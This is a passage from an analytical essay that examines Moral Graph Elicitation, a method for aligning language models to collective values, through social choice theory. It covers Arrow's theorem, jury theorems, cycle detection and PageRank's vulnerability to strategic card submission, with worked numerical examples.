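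In the 2023 study, the veto eliminated only two candidate upgrades. But participants read stories written to make each change look like progress, so opposition might be more common if they read a case for each direction.

The veto also cannot guarantee a graph without cycles. The thresholds in the table work only if the same people rank all the values. When different people judge each pair, even requiring unanimity can produce a cycle, as it did in the example with 15 people, so the organisers still needed a separate step to remove cycles.

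### The price of a single winner

Developers who keep the separate judgments as they are must accept a graph with unranked pairs and possibly cycles. They may find several undominated values in a context, or none, and then have to leave the choice to the model or use another method. This is a drawback for anyone who needs a training target, but the graph does not show more agreement than participants expressed.

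PageRank produces an answer in every context by giving up independence. Many familiar voting rules also give it up. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points according to its place on every ballot, so moving one option can reverse the order of two others. Voters in an ordinary election rank a known list of candidates, but in MGE, language models help to shape the list and choose which pairs people compare. Without independence, those choices can determine which of two values wins even if everyone's view of the two stays the same.

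## What kind of input a wisdom judgment is

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, whatever question they were asked. Another defence of the moral graph is that people may provide information when they judge wisdom that they don't provide when they state preferences.

### The argument from richer information

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that MGE may overcome some impasses of social choice theory, and they state two premises for this hope in an appendix. They accept Sen's view that preferences alone are too limited a basis for good collective decisions, and they hold that MGE also records the values behind preferences, how those values relate to one another, and the contexts in which each applies.

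For the conclusion to follow, the added information must also be of a kind that affects whether Arrow's theorem applies, and the aggregation rule must use it.

### Strength of preference and comparisons between people

Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem still holds even if people report how strongly they prefer each option, unless there is also some way to compare one person's welfare with another's.

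Suppose a model that advises parents could follow either the discipline card or the curiosity card. The table shows how well off two users, Dana and Eli, would be in each case.

| Card the model follows | Dana | Eli | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Curiosity | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Each user prefers a different card, so a vote is tied. A utilitarian rule, which maximizes total welfare, selects discipline, while a maximin rule, which maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off, selects curiosity. But if nobody knows how Eli's scale relates to Dana's, multiplying his scores by ten describes his preferences just as well. He then gives discipline 30 and curiosity 40, and both results reverse. Curiosity has the higher total, by 45 to 38, and discipline has the higher minimum, by 8 to 5. Without a common scale, neither rule gives a definite answer.

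Independence then removes whatever strength of preference could have added, because it limits the rule to each person's scores for the two options being ranked. If everyone's scale has its own zero and unit, a change of scale can turn those two scores into any other two in the same order, so only the order is left. A third option's score would make it possible to compare the gaps between scores, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot use it. For example, if Dana gave a third option a score of 2, the gap between discipline and curiosity would equal the gap between curiosity and the third option on every version of her scale.

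Comparing welfare between people changes the result. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) sets out what maximin and utilitarianism each require. Maximin needs a single order of welfare levels across people, so that we can say Eli is worse off with discipline than Dana is with curiosity. Utilitarianism needs a common unit of welfare, so that Dana's gain of three from discipline can outweigh Eli's loss of one. Given such comparisons, both rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions, as long as the independence condition lets them use people's welfare levels for the two options and not just each person's ranking of them.

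The comparisons don't have to be exact. Sen suggests that people can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if they can't compare everyone's welfare precisely. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less optimistic. He finds that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the feasible rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

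MGE collects no information of this kind. A participant answers yes, no or not sure, which doesn't show how strong the judgment is or how its strength compares with another person's. The organisers could ask how much wiser the new value is on a scale from one to ten, but one person's seven might mean the same as another's four, which is the same problem as Eli's unknown scale.

The appendix's first premise also needs qualifying, because poor information is only one source of the impasse. Baccelli reports that most social choice theorists now see two ways to avoid it, comparing people's welfare or relaxing independence. PageRank relaxes independence, and it would also do so if each arrow recorded which of two values most people preferred, so the ranking doesn't depend on wisdom judgments to avoid Arrow's theorem.

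Baccelli thinks that dropping independence and allowing comparisons between people are more alike than they look, because a rule that drops independence brings in such comparisons indirectly. The Borda count, for example, treats one step down a ballot as worth the same for every voter.

### Preferences, meta-rankings and extended sympathy

Even if wisdom judgments don't measure welfare, they might resemble other inputs that economists have proposed as richer than preferences. Sen suggested in the 1970s that people also have meta-rankings, which rank the preferences they could have. Arrow discussed comparisons based on "extended sympathy", in which someone judges whether it is better to be one person in one situation or a different person in a different situation.

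| Input | What the person compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two options | I want advice that stresses discipline |
| Meta-ranking | Two sets of preferences they could have | I wish I were a parent who wanted the other advice |
| Extended sympathy | Two people's positions | It is better to be Dana with the curiosity card than Eli with the discipline card |
| Wisdom judgment | Two values someone could choose by in a context | She became wiser when she moved from discipline to curiosity |

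The same parent, with homework due tomorrow, might want a reply about discipline tonight and also agree that the woman in the story became wiser when she gave discipline up. A wisdom judgment is close to a meta-ranking, since in both a person steps back from what they happen to want. But a meta-ranking is about oneself, while a participant in MGE judges a stranger and can think the stranger has grown wiser without wishing to change in the same way.

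*Full-Stack Alignment* rejects meta-preferences as a repair for preference-based models. Edelman and colleagues argue that such repairs bring in ideas about what is good for people from outside the preference framework, so it would be better to represent those ideas openly. That may be a good reason to ask about wisdom, but it does not help with Arrow's theorem. Because a meta-ranking is still a ranking, combining people's conflicting meta-rankings raises the same problem, with possible sets of preferences as the options.

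Extended sympathy is more promising because it supplies the comparisons that maximin needs. It compares one person's position under one option with another person's position under another. The story task is similar in that participants imagine someone's life before and after a change, but the story has only one character, and the two options are the values themselves. To apply maximin, the organisers would have to ask a different question, such as whether a religious teenager advised by a model that follows one value would be worse off than a secular parent advised by a model that follows another.

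Even then, participants would disagree about the answers. Sen notes that if welfare comparisons are matters of opinion, combining those opinions itself looks like a social choice problem.

### Which information the count uses

Sen (2011) observes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that every procedure uses some kinds of information and ignores others, and that procedures differ largely in what they ignore. Majority rule, for example, ignores how strongly people feel.

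Once everyone has answered, the lists of what people attend to, the interviews and the reasoning in the stories have no effect on how MGE aggregates the answers. If someone replaced the text of every values card with a random number and deleted all the stories, the software could still count the answers for each pair, draw the same upgrades and calculate the same PageRank scores. It needs the context labels only to keep the counts for each context separate.

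An upgrade also doesn't record why people accepted it. A participant who answers yes may accept the reason in the story, have a different reason, or simply like the character. Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ordering cannot show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. An arrow labelled with a context holds more information than an ordering does, but it also leaves out this kind of reason.

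Arrow's theorem would also apply to a rule that took the content of the cards into account. It covers every rule for a given list of options, including rules designed by someone who knows what the options are. Sen points out that neutrality, which means ignoring the nature of the options, follows from Arrow's assumptions and isn't one of them. An organiser could, for example, require more agreement for upgrades between religious values, but if the resulting rule met all of Arrow's other conditions, it would still have a dictator.

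Facts about the participants would not be enough by themselves to avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose the rule gave a special role to people who had faced a decision about abortion. For any given set of life histories, it would still turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. If it accepted every combination of rankings and met Arrow's other conditions, it would therefore have a dictator, and the life histories could only affect who that was. The information has to concern each person's relation to the particular options and go beyond how that person ranks them, as comparable welfare levels do.

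*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* describes two more kinds of information that questions about pairs can miss. Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who judges an automated system by several priorities at once. Some priorities, such as equal treatment, concern the system's behaviour across many cases. A participant who wants a model to treat religious and secular users alike cannot express this by judging one pair of values in one context. Priorities can also conflict so strongly that a person has no settled answer, and a forced choice then hides the conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. MGE offers a "not sure" option, but that answer does not distinguish a participant torn between two values from one who did not understand the story.

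A good reply to all this is that the rich data can change people's views before they answer, because it shapes which pairs they judge and the content of the stories they read. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with deliberative democracy, in which people learn from one another before they vote. In their survey, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

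This is a more plausible account of how MGE might help, but it differs from the argument in the appendix. Arrow requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, and real groups don't produce every combination. Sen gives the example of dividing a cake. If everyone wants the largest slice, majority rule is thoroughly inconsistent, because a majority can always gain at someone else's expense. An electorate outraged by a famine, however, may be almost unanimous. If questions about wisdom produce answers more like those in the famine case, majority rule may rarely be inconsistent.

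Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the changes. But participants judged only pairs that the software had chosen as plausible improvements, each with a story in favour. The evidence would be more persuasive if they had also agreed about pairs chosen at random. Whoever controls the software's prompts also has some of the power of a chair who sets the order of votes.

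### Wisdom as a matter of fact

If one value really is wiser than another in a context, a participant's judgment is a belief about that fact, and it can be mistaken in a way that a preference cannot. The best aggregation rule might then be the one most likely to identify the wiser value.

It is not obvious what fact a wisdom judgment would be about. The definition used by Klingefjord and colleagues suggests a psychological fact, namely whether people who learn to choose by curiosity stop needing to choose by discipline. Researchers could check this by following parents for a few years. A more ambitious answer is that wisdom is a moral fact. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are facts about what a group of well-informed, impartial advisors would prefer.

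Adler (2016) shows in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that this second answer can bring the original problem back. If the advisors necessarily agree, their shared ranking is the result. If they can disagree in any way, only a unanimity rule satisfies independence, equal treatment of the advisors and two versions of the Pareto condition, and that rule ranks options only as far as the advisors agree. Making people better informed and more impartial therefore helps only if it also brings them closer to agreement.

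Beliefs also have to be consistent with one another, and the majority's beliefs can be inconsistent even when each individual's are consistent. The field of judgment aggregation studies this problem. Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describe the field as the theory of combining opinions on logically connected issues. In the next table, three judges consider three values, and "no" means the order is reversed.

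| | Is B wiser than A? | Is C wiser than B? | Is C wiser than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majority's three answers form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox with beliefs instead of preferences. If the third question is whether the first two statements are both true, the same pattern of answers means that a majority accepts each statement separately but rejects their combination.

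In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two separate statements and their combination. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of answers from each judge, treats all judges alike, and settles each statement by the same method, using only the answers about that statement. The group's answers will then sometimes be incomplete or inconsistent.

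Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case of a result of this type. They translate each ranking into yes-or-no judgments on statements such as "B is better than A", and treat the requirements of a ranking, such as transitivity, as laws of logic. Given that C is better than B, "B is better than A" then implies "C is better than A". With three or more options, chains of such implications connect every statement to every other. They prove that when statements are linked closely enough in this way, only a dictatorship can accept all consistent combinations of individual judgments, respect unanimity, decide each statement separately, and always give complete and consistent answers.

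So describing the answers as beliefs does not remove the difficulty. A defender of the moral graph could avoid it by denying that wisdom judgments are logically linked, but there would then be no justification for using PageRank to pass support along chains of upgrades.

Still, the factual reading gives the best justification for violating independence. If a group is choosing between A and C by preference, it is hard to see why anyone's opinion of B should matter. But if the group wants to know whether C is wiser than A, and wisdom is transitive, it should count evidence that B is wiser than A and that C is wiser than B. Whether to trust the result depends on how reliable the individual upgrades are.

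### How reliable a majority could be

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when each judge is more likely than not to be right and the judges' judgments are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. With an odd number of judges, the majority is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If each of 15 independent judges is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Even if all of the 2023 study's roughly 1,500 judgments had concerned the 71 candidate pairs that the Meaning Alignment Institute counted, each pair would have received only about 21 on average. A majority of 21 such judges is right about 83% of the time. At that rate, majorities would be wrong about 12 of the 71 pairs. PageRank gives weight to chains of links, and majorities would get all three links of a three-step chain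 right only about 56% of the time, assuming their errors were unrelated.

The theorem also implies that if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right 21% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the competence condition separately for each possible state of the world. For MGE, this means participants would have to recognise real gains in wisdom more than half the time and also reject false ones more than half the time. Someone who is persuaded by nine stories out of ten, whatever their merits, is right 90% of the time about real gains but 10% of the time about false ones, so a majority of such participants would approve almost everything.

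It is even more doubtful that the judges are independent. Everyone who judges a pair may have read the same GPT-4 story, which argues for one direction. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study the equivalent problem in a courtroom. Jurors see only the evidence presented at the trial, not the crime itself, and if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

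For example, suppose a story points its readers towards the truth 75% of the time, and each reader independently follows it 70% of the time. Each reader is right 60% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The majority is right much less often than it would be if the readers were fully independent and each still right 60% of the time.

| Judges | Majority right if judges are independent | Majority right if all read one story |
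|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 79% | 72% |
| 21 | 83% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 500 | More than 99.99% | 75% |

With 15 judges the loss is modest, but recruiting more people barely helps. This matters to Klingefjord and colleagues, who want a method that finds wiser values as more people take part. Judges would gain information from reading one another's views, but 500 readers of one story add little to what 21 have already shown. The real figures could be better or worse than those in this example, since nobody has measured how often the stories mislead.

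Errors may also be correlated across pairs, because one model wrote all the stories. If GPT-4 tends to write more convincingly about curiosity than about discipline, many upgrades could be biased toward curiosity, and PageRank would count them as independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point that a large group of voters who copy a few opinion leaders is no more reliable than a small number of independent people.

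Removing the stories would not be an easy solution, because comparing two abstract cards is hard, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that people could judge wisdom in the intended sense when they had a story to read. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and independence are generally in tension. The stories are an example, since they help people understand a pair but also make their answers less independent.

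Using several stories for each pair, written by different people or models, would make the judgments depend less on any one story. The organisers could also give some participants a story about moving from discipline to curiosity and others a story about moving back. If most readers approved of both changes, the answers would reflect how persuasive the writing was. Klingefjord and colleagues propose going further by replacing the generated stories with accounts of real changes taken from users' own conversations. Each account would then come from a different person's life, although someone would still have to choose which ones to show.

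Better information about the judges could help too. When some people are known to be more reliable than others, the most accurate rule is a majority vote weighted in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time should count more than five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. This rule compares people, as Sen recommended, but by their reliability instead of their welfare. MGE's test for upgrades counts every answer equally, even though the interviews sometimes reveal who has relevant experience.

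## Cycles among wisdom judgments

If most upgrades are reliable and wisdom is transitive, the upgrades in a context should all lead in roughly the same direction. A cycle would then suggest that something had gone wrong, and a graph with few cycles would be evidence that people share a sense of what is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret their result this way, calling their graph coherent because it had "only one small cycle". The strength of this evidence depends on how easily cycles arise and how many a graph of this size would contain by chance.

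### Cycles without inconsistent people

Suppose Nora, Omar and Pia each judge a different pair of values. Their three answers form a cycle, and each upgrade has the support of everyone asked about it. The last two columns of the table give two sets of full rankings, from wisest to least wise, that fit these answers equally well.

| Participant | Pair judged | Answer | Possible ranking 1 | Possible ranking 2 |
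|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A and B | B is wiser | B, A, C | C, B, A |
| Omar | B and C | C is wiser | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Pia | C and A | A is wiser | A, C, B | A, C, B |

With the first set of rankings, the cycle would remain even if all three people judged every pair, because each upgrade would still win by two to one, as in Condorcet's paradox. With the second set, C would beat both other values if everyone judged every pair. The cycle appears only because the software gave the pair C and A only to Pia, and the other two people disagree with her about it. Endriss and Grandi give a simpler example of how combining partial answers can violate transitivity. If one person submits only an arrow from x to y and another only an arrow from y to z, neither violates transitivity, but the combined graph does because it has no arrow from x to z.

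Larger panels make accidental cycles rarer but don't eliminate them. Suppose two thirds of the public rank the values C, B, A and the rest rank them A, C, B. If everyone judged every pair, C would win and there would be no cycle. If five randomly chosen people judge each pair, the panel comparing C with A sides with the minority 21% of the time, and a cycle appears 17% of the time. With 15 people per pair, a cycle appears 8% of the time.

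The threshold calculated earlier (over two thirds for three values, over 90% for ten) guarantees a graph without cycles only if everyone ranks every value, because it relies on each person rejecting at least one arrow in any cycle. If Nora held the second ranking, she would have rejected the arrow from C to A, but nobody asked her about it, so her objection wasn't counted.

The organisers could recover part of this protection without asking for more answers, because each participant already judges three stories, enough to cover all three pairs among three values. If 15 people each judged the moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A without contradicting themselves, each could say yes to at most two, for a total of at most 30. If each upgrade needed support from more than two thirds of them, meaning at least 11 people, a cycle would require 33 yes answers and could not form. Longer cycles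 could still form across groups of participants.

### Whether "wiser than" is transitive

One person could also accept every step of a cycle. Before writing a story, the software identifies what the two values are both really about, and it does this separately for each pair. A participant might approve of a move from discipline to curiosity because both are about achievement and curiosity leads to it more reliably. They might also approve of a move from curiosity to play because both are about enjoyment, and of a move from play back to discipline because both are about lasting satisfaction, which people who only play tend to miss.

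The definition that Klingefjord and colleagues use seems to rule out such a cycle. It holds that someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the old one. If curiosity makes discipline unnecessary and play makes curiosity unnecessary, a person who chooses by play should not need discipline either. At least one of the three yes answers must therefore have fallen short of this definition. The likely cause is the change of subject from achievement to enjoyment to satisfaction. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus, but here it is spread over several stories, so it can't be seen in any single one.

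In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add upgrades for people to check, but only if a series of sound upgrades does not produce "a biased or bizarre moral graph". Long chains of human judgments carry the same risk, and the evidence that Klingefjord and colleagues offer for transitivity covers only one step.

The organisers could test transitivity directly with little effort. Wherever participants have accepted upgrades from value A to value B and from B to C, the organisers could ask other people whether moving from A to C is an upgrade, and whether moving from C to A is. Transitivity would hold for those three values if most people accepted the move from A to C and rejected the move from C to A.

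### How many cycles to expect by chance

The 2023 study found one small cycle, left roughly 4% of conflicts unresolved, and dropped two of 71 candidate upgrades because their direction was contested. The 4% may come from counting the cycle together with the two contested pairs, which would make three conflicts out of 71, or 4.2%.

The 2023 report and the 2024 paper differ on when the organisers dealt with the cycle. According to the report, the institute made no upgrade where it would create a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues write that they ignored the cycle's edges when aggregating the graph. The difference matters because if software blocks every edge that would complete a cycle, the graph will have no cycles whatever people think, and the informative number would be how many edges it blocked.

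Even if there was exactly one cycle, having so few is weak evidence of a shared direction. The 100 upgrades cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs. Placing 100 arrows on random pairs would fully connect only about two sets of three values. The three arrows in each set can point in eight ways, two of which form a cycle. With random directions, such graphs would average about 0.5 three-value cycles, and roughly nine in ten would have at most one. The next table extends the calculation to longer cycles.

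| Values in the loop | Average number of loops, ignoring direction | Average number of cycles with coin-flip directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 0.34 |

A graph with random edge directions would therefore have about 1.7 cycles of up to six values on average. The observed graph has one, which is slightly fewer but could easily be due to chance.

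The moral graph avoids most of the risk of cycles because people never compared most of the pairs. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates the risk when people rank every option at random. Any three options form a cycle with probability at least 1/18, so the chance of a cycle somewhere among n options is at least 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. For 85 options, this lower bound is about 80%.

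The baseline of 0.5 is rough because it assumes upgrades link random pairs of values. The software shows people similar values to compare, which clusters the upgrades. If they fell evenly into three separate groups of values, one for each scenario, the expected number of three-value cycles would rise from about 0.5 to 1.5. But a cycle whose upgrades come from different contexts isn't a contradiction, and excluding such cycles lowers the expected number.

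The data the institute released with its report could provide a better baseline. Researchers could keep every pair and its context, restore the arrows of the deleted cycle, and then reverse each arrow with probability 1/2. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how often random directions produce as few cycles as the real graph has. If only 2% of the shuffled graphs had so few, the real directions would be far more orderly than chance, but if 60% did, finding a single cycle would be almost no evidence of order.

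Even a graph with few or no cycles might reflect GPT-4's ranking of values more than the public's. In the version with three answers, a "no" did not count as support for the opposite move. If GPT-4 ranked the values consistently and always wrote stories that led towards the higher-ranked one, no combination of answers could produce a cycle. The institute describes the two upgrades it dropped as "bidirectional", so people may have judged some pairs in both directions, and those pairs would be the most useful to examine.

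A new study could avoid gaps by taking ten values in one context and collecting 15 judgments on each of the 45 pairs, with stories in both directions. That would take 675 judgments, less than half the number in the 2023 study. If each pair were decided by a coin flip, there would be 30 three-value cycles on average, so finding only one or two would be strong evidence that people agree about which values are wiser.

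Agreement on direction is more impressive than the cycle count. If 15 people chose a direction at random, 12 or more would agree only 3.5% of the time. At that rate, two or three of 71 pairs would show that much agreement, but the institute dropped only two for lacking it. Some of this agreement may come from stories that argued for one side. These figures also leave out any pairs that failed because answers were scattered between "unrelated" and "not sure". Still, participants could have said that the person became less wise, and apparently few did.

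### Ways to break a cycle

*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out that when a cycle exists, no ranking can agree with the result of every pairwise contest. The organisers have to override some judgments or accept a tie. Suppose 15 people judge each of the following moves, and everyone who rejects a move thinks the reverse move is wiser.

| Upgrade | In favour | Against |
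|---|---|---|
| D to A | 15 | 0 |
| A to B | 14 | 1 |
| B to C | 12 | 3 |
| C to A | 9 | 6 |

The last three upgrades form a cycle, and the one from C to A is clearly the weakest. Ignoring all three, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with their cycle, would leave only the upgrade from D to A. PageRank would then score A at 1.85 and every other value at 1, so A would win even though 14 of the 15 people who compared A with B thought B was wiser.

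Ranked pairs, a voting rule, takes the upgrades from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would close a loop with those already kept. It keeps the first three and drops the move from C to A, so C wins. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. C wins here too, because the ranking C, B, A, D contradicts 13 judgments and the next best contradicts 19. A more cautious option is to treat everything in the top cycle (A, B and C) as joint winners and exclude only D.

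| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Delete the whole cycle, then use PageRank | A |
| Leave the cycle in and use PageRank | A, narrowly |
| Ranked pairs | C |
| Kemeny's rule | C |
| Keep the top cycle | A, B and C tie |

PageRank can handle cycles, so the organisers didn't have to delete this one. But keeping it doesn't help here, because D's support enters the cycle at A and shrinks slightly with each step.

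Deleting whole cycles also makes sabotage easier. A group that dislikes C can remove the much stronger upgrades from A to B and from B to C just by winning one narrow majority for a move from C back to A. Ranked pairs would drop only the arrow from C to A.

Endriss and Grandi note that rules like Kemeny's, which minimise the distance between the collective result and the individual ones, are usually too slow to compute for large problems. This should rarely matter within one context, because ten values have about 3.6 million possible rankings, which a computer can check quickly.

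Panels of different sizes are more troublesome. If five out of five people accept one upgrade and 14 out of 20 accept another, the first has a higher share of support, but the second has a larger margin (eight votes rather than five). If one had to be overridden, Kemeny's rule would override the unanimous panel of five. Ranked pairs could override either, depending on how the organisers measure strength. Before using any of these rules, the organisers should collect more answers about the pairs in the cycle. If the cycle came from small panels, it will probably disappear. If it remains and its arrows are about equally strong, declaring a tie is more honest than picking the value that lost the weakest contest.

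### Balancing values

Some cycles do no harm. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people can often resolve a real conflict by finding a balancing value that both sides consider wiser than their own. This value might show how to honour both values at once, or draw attention to a more basic concern. In the parenting scenario, for example, discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment might form a cycle. A further card might direct attention to whether the boy is bored, tired or unhappy, which would help determine which of the three he needs.

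If participants judge this card, E, to be wiser than every member of the cycle, it wins without any deletions:

A → B → C → A

A, B, C → E

E is undominated, and A, B and C each lead to it. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, PageRank gives E a score of 3.22 and the other three 1.74 each. The order of A, B and C is still unsettled, but this matters only if developers train the model on the whole ranking rather than just the winner.

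People need to compare E with all three values in the loop. If they judged only the move from C to E, E would still be the only undominated value, but it would score 2.58 and C would score 3.71. The loop would keep returning support to C, so the model would learn a value that participants had judged less wise than E.

MGE has no step for finding missing balancing values. Every card comes from an interview with a participant, so a balancing value is available only if someone expressed it. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that curiosity and a healthy family environment stayed unranked because there is no obvious balancing value for deciding when each applies. The organisers could show participants a cycle or an unranked pair and ask what someone who cared about all of the values would pay attention to. A card written for this purpose might be too vague to guide a model, like the principles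 Klingefjord and colleagues criticise in Collective Constitutional AI, but its list of things to attend to would make the vagueness easier to notice.

### Cycles as a sign of conflict over power

Klingefjord and colleagues expect some questions to have no balancing value, because one group can gain only if another loses, and they expect these questions to produce cycles. In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute predicted that groups in such a conflict will stop asking what is wise and claim that whatever value protects their interests is the more comprehensive one, so the groups' answers will point in opposite directions.

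The institute wanted the process to fail openly when wisdom judgments formed a cycle. It proposed "aggressively" removing the edges related to the cycle, erasing the related votes, and moving the question to a method better suited to negotiation. This is a reason to prefer deletion to ranked pairs, since a rule that always finds a winner could make the outcome of a power struggle look like a finding about wisdom.

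But cycles are a poor way to detect such struggles. Small panels can produce a cycle when there is no conflict. More seriously, a conflict between two united groups produces no cycle if everyone judges every pair. If 60% of people rank the values one way and 40% rank them the opposite way, the larger group wins every comparison and the graph reproduces its ranking. The institute specifically wanted to stop larger groups from using the process against minorities, and looking for cycles would miss the plainest case. The 2023 test for upgrades would do better, because a substantial minority could block each arrow, but the simple majority test in the 2024 paper would let every arrow through.

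Klingefjord and colleagues suggest handling the conflicts they do detect by either splitting into separate personalised models or using another method, such as voting. Separate models seem reasonable for advice that mainly concerns one household, such as how to get a child to do homework. They are less suitable when a model's behaviour affects people other than its user. They also conflict with one of the project's original aims, since the institute hoped that a single widely trusted model would keep models tuned to compete in marketing and politics from proliferating.

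A vote would give everyone the same model, but the result would depend on the voting rule. Pairwise majority voting could reproduce the cycle. Counting first choices would produce a winner, but most people might consider another value wiser than the winner.

### Agreement produced by deliberation

Political theorists have proposed another way to avoid cycles, by using discussion to change people's views before they vote. Discussion can prevent cycles without making everyone agree if it makes their preferences single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no cycles and the median voter's favourite wins.

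For example, three approaches to parenting might run from strict rules, through guided routines, to free exploration. Someone who likes strict rules best should put free exploration last, and someone who likes routines best can rank the other two either way. Only the two rankings that put routines last don't fit this order. In Condorcet's paradox, each option is last on someone's list, so whichever one goes in the middle, someone's ranking doesn't fit.

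*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion moves people towards this pattern. It used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers questions, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in small group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and then answers the questions again. The researchers measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. With three options and no ties, this share is always at least two thirds, its value in Condorcet's example.

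The share generally rose after deliberation. It rose more on issues that people had thought about less beforehand, and among participants who seemed to have learned the most. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase, so the change was not just a side effect of people coming to want the same thing.

List and colleagues think that much of the effect comes from "meta-agreement", or agreement about what is at stake. People discussing energy might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn to place coal at the cheap and dirty end, wind power at the clean and expensive end, and natural gas in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by distance from it. List and colleagues also allow for a more superficial explanation, that people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with.

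Conformity can also make cycles rarer. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) describes a simulation in which agents adjust their rankings to those of others with similar views. When the agents responded to a wide enough range of others, cycles became much rarer, but fewer distinct rankings survived. A low number of cycles can therefore result from herding as well as from understanding.

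Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement may demand more than ordinary agreement and leaves little room for pluralism. They consider a choice between banning religious schools, allowing private ones and funding them publicly. These options form a line if the issue is how available religious education should be. But someone who cares mostly about equality between rich and poor families could reasonably put private schools last, because only some families can afford them. That ranking doesn't fit the line. To make it fit, the person would have to accept that availability is the issue, which is part of what people disagree about.

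The objection applies especially to the abortion scenario, where some participants care most about faith and others about autonomy. Placing all their values on a single line would force one group to describe its concerns in the other's terms. The moral graph can instead keep the two sets of values on separate branches. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the religious branch had its own winner, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which many participants accepted as wiser than simple adherence to religious teaching. Leaving the branches unranked against each other avoids cycles between them without requiring meta-agreement, as long as nobody needs a single winner from both.

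Deliberation might help within a branch, but MGE offers only a limited form of it. Participants read stories alone, and each story compares two values by whatever good they share, so the stories don't encourage people to place all the values in a context on one line. Three answers per person are also too few to show whether rankings are single-peaked. The organisers could test this by asking some participants to rank every card in a context before and after reading the stories.

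Single-peaked rankings would not guarantee a graph without cycles when different people judge each pair. The second set of rankings for Nora, Omar and Pia is single-peaked, with C in the middle of the line, yet their three answers form a cycle. Black's result that single-peaked rankings prevent cycles depends on counting everyone's view of every pair, so avoiding cycles would require larger panels drawn from the same population as well as better deliberation.

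## PageRank as a way of ranking values

Ranking values by PageRank violates independence, and it can violate weak Pareto when people judge only some of the pairs. How much these violations matter depends on how easily they occur and which values benefit.

The seven-value example used earlier shows both. A1, A2 and A3 each have an upgrade to B, B has an upgrade to C, and G has an upgrade to F. With a damping factor of 0.85 and equal weight on every upgrade, C ranks first with a score of 4.02, followed by B with 3.55 and F with 1.85.

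### Small changes that produce a different winner

Suppose participants submit three more values, and everyone asked judges each of them less wise than F. F now has four upgrades leading to it:

F = 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.40

F overtakes C, although nobody has compared the two or changed their mind about either. Anyone who wants F to win therefore has a reason to submit worse versions of it. Changing one item on a card's list might be enough to stop the software from merging the card with the original. The people who submit such cards would probably also judge them, because participants see stories close to their own values.

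This can happen without anyone cheating. If parents who care about curiosity write four slightly different cards and parents who care about discipline all write the same one, the best curiosity card starts with an advantage. If the software merged the four values below F into one, F would fall back to 1.85 and C would win again. The winner can therefore depend on how strictly the software merges cards.

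For the second change, return to the original example and let seven values instead of three have upgrades to B:

B = 1 + 0.85 × 7 = 6.95

C = 1 + 0.85 × 6.95 = 6.91

B now outranks C, even if everyone who compared them thought C was wiser. C's only support comes from B, so C scores 1 + dB, where d is the damping factor. B outranks C when B > 1 + dB, which is the same as

B > 1/(1 − d)

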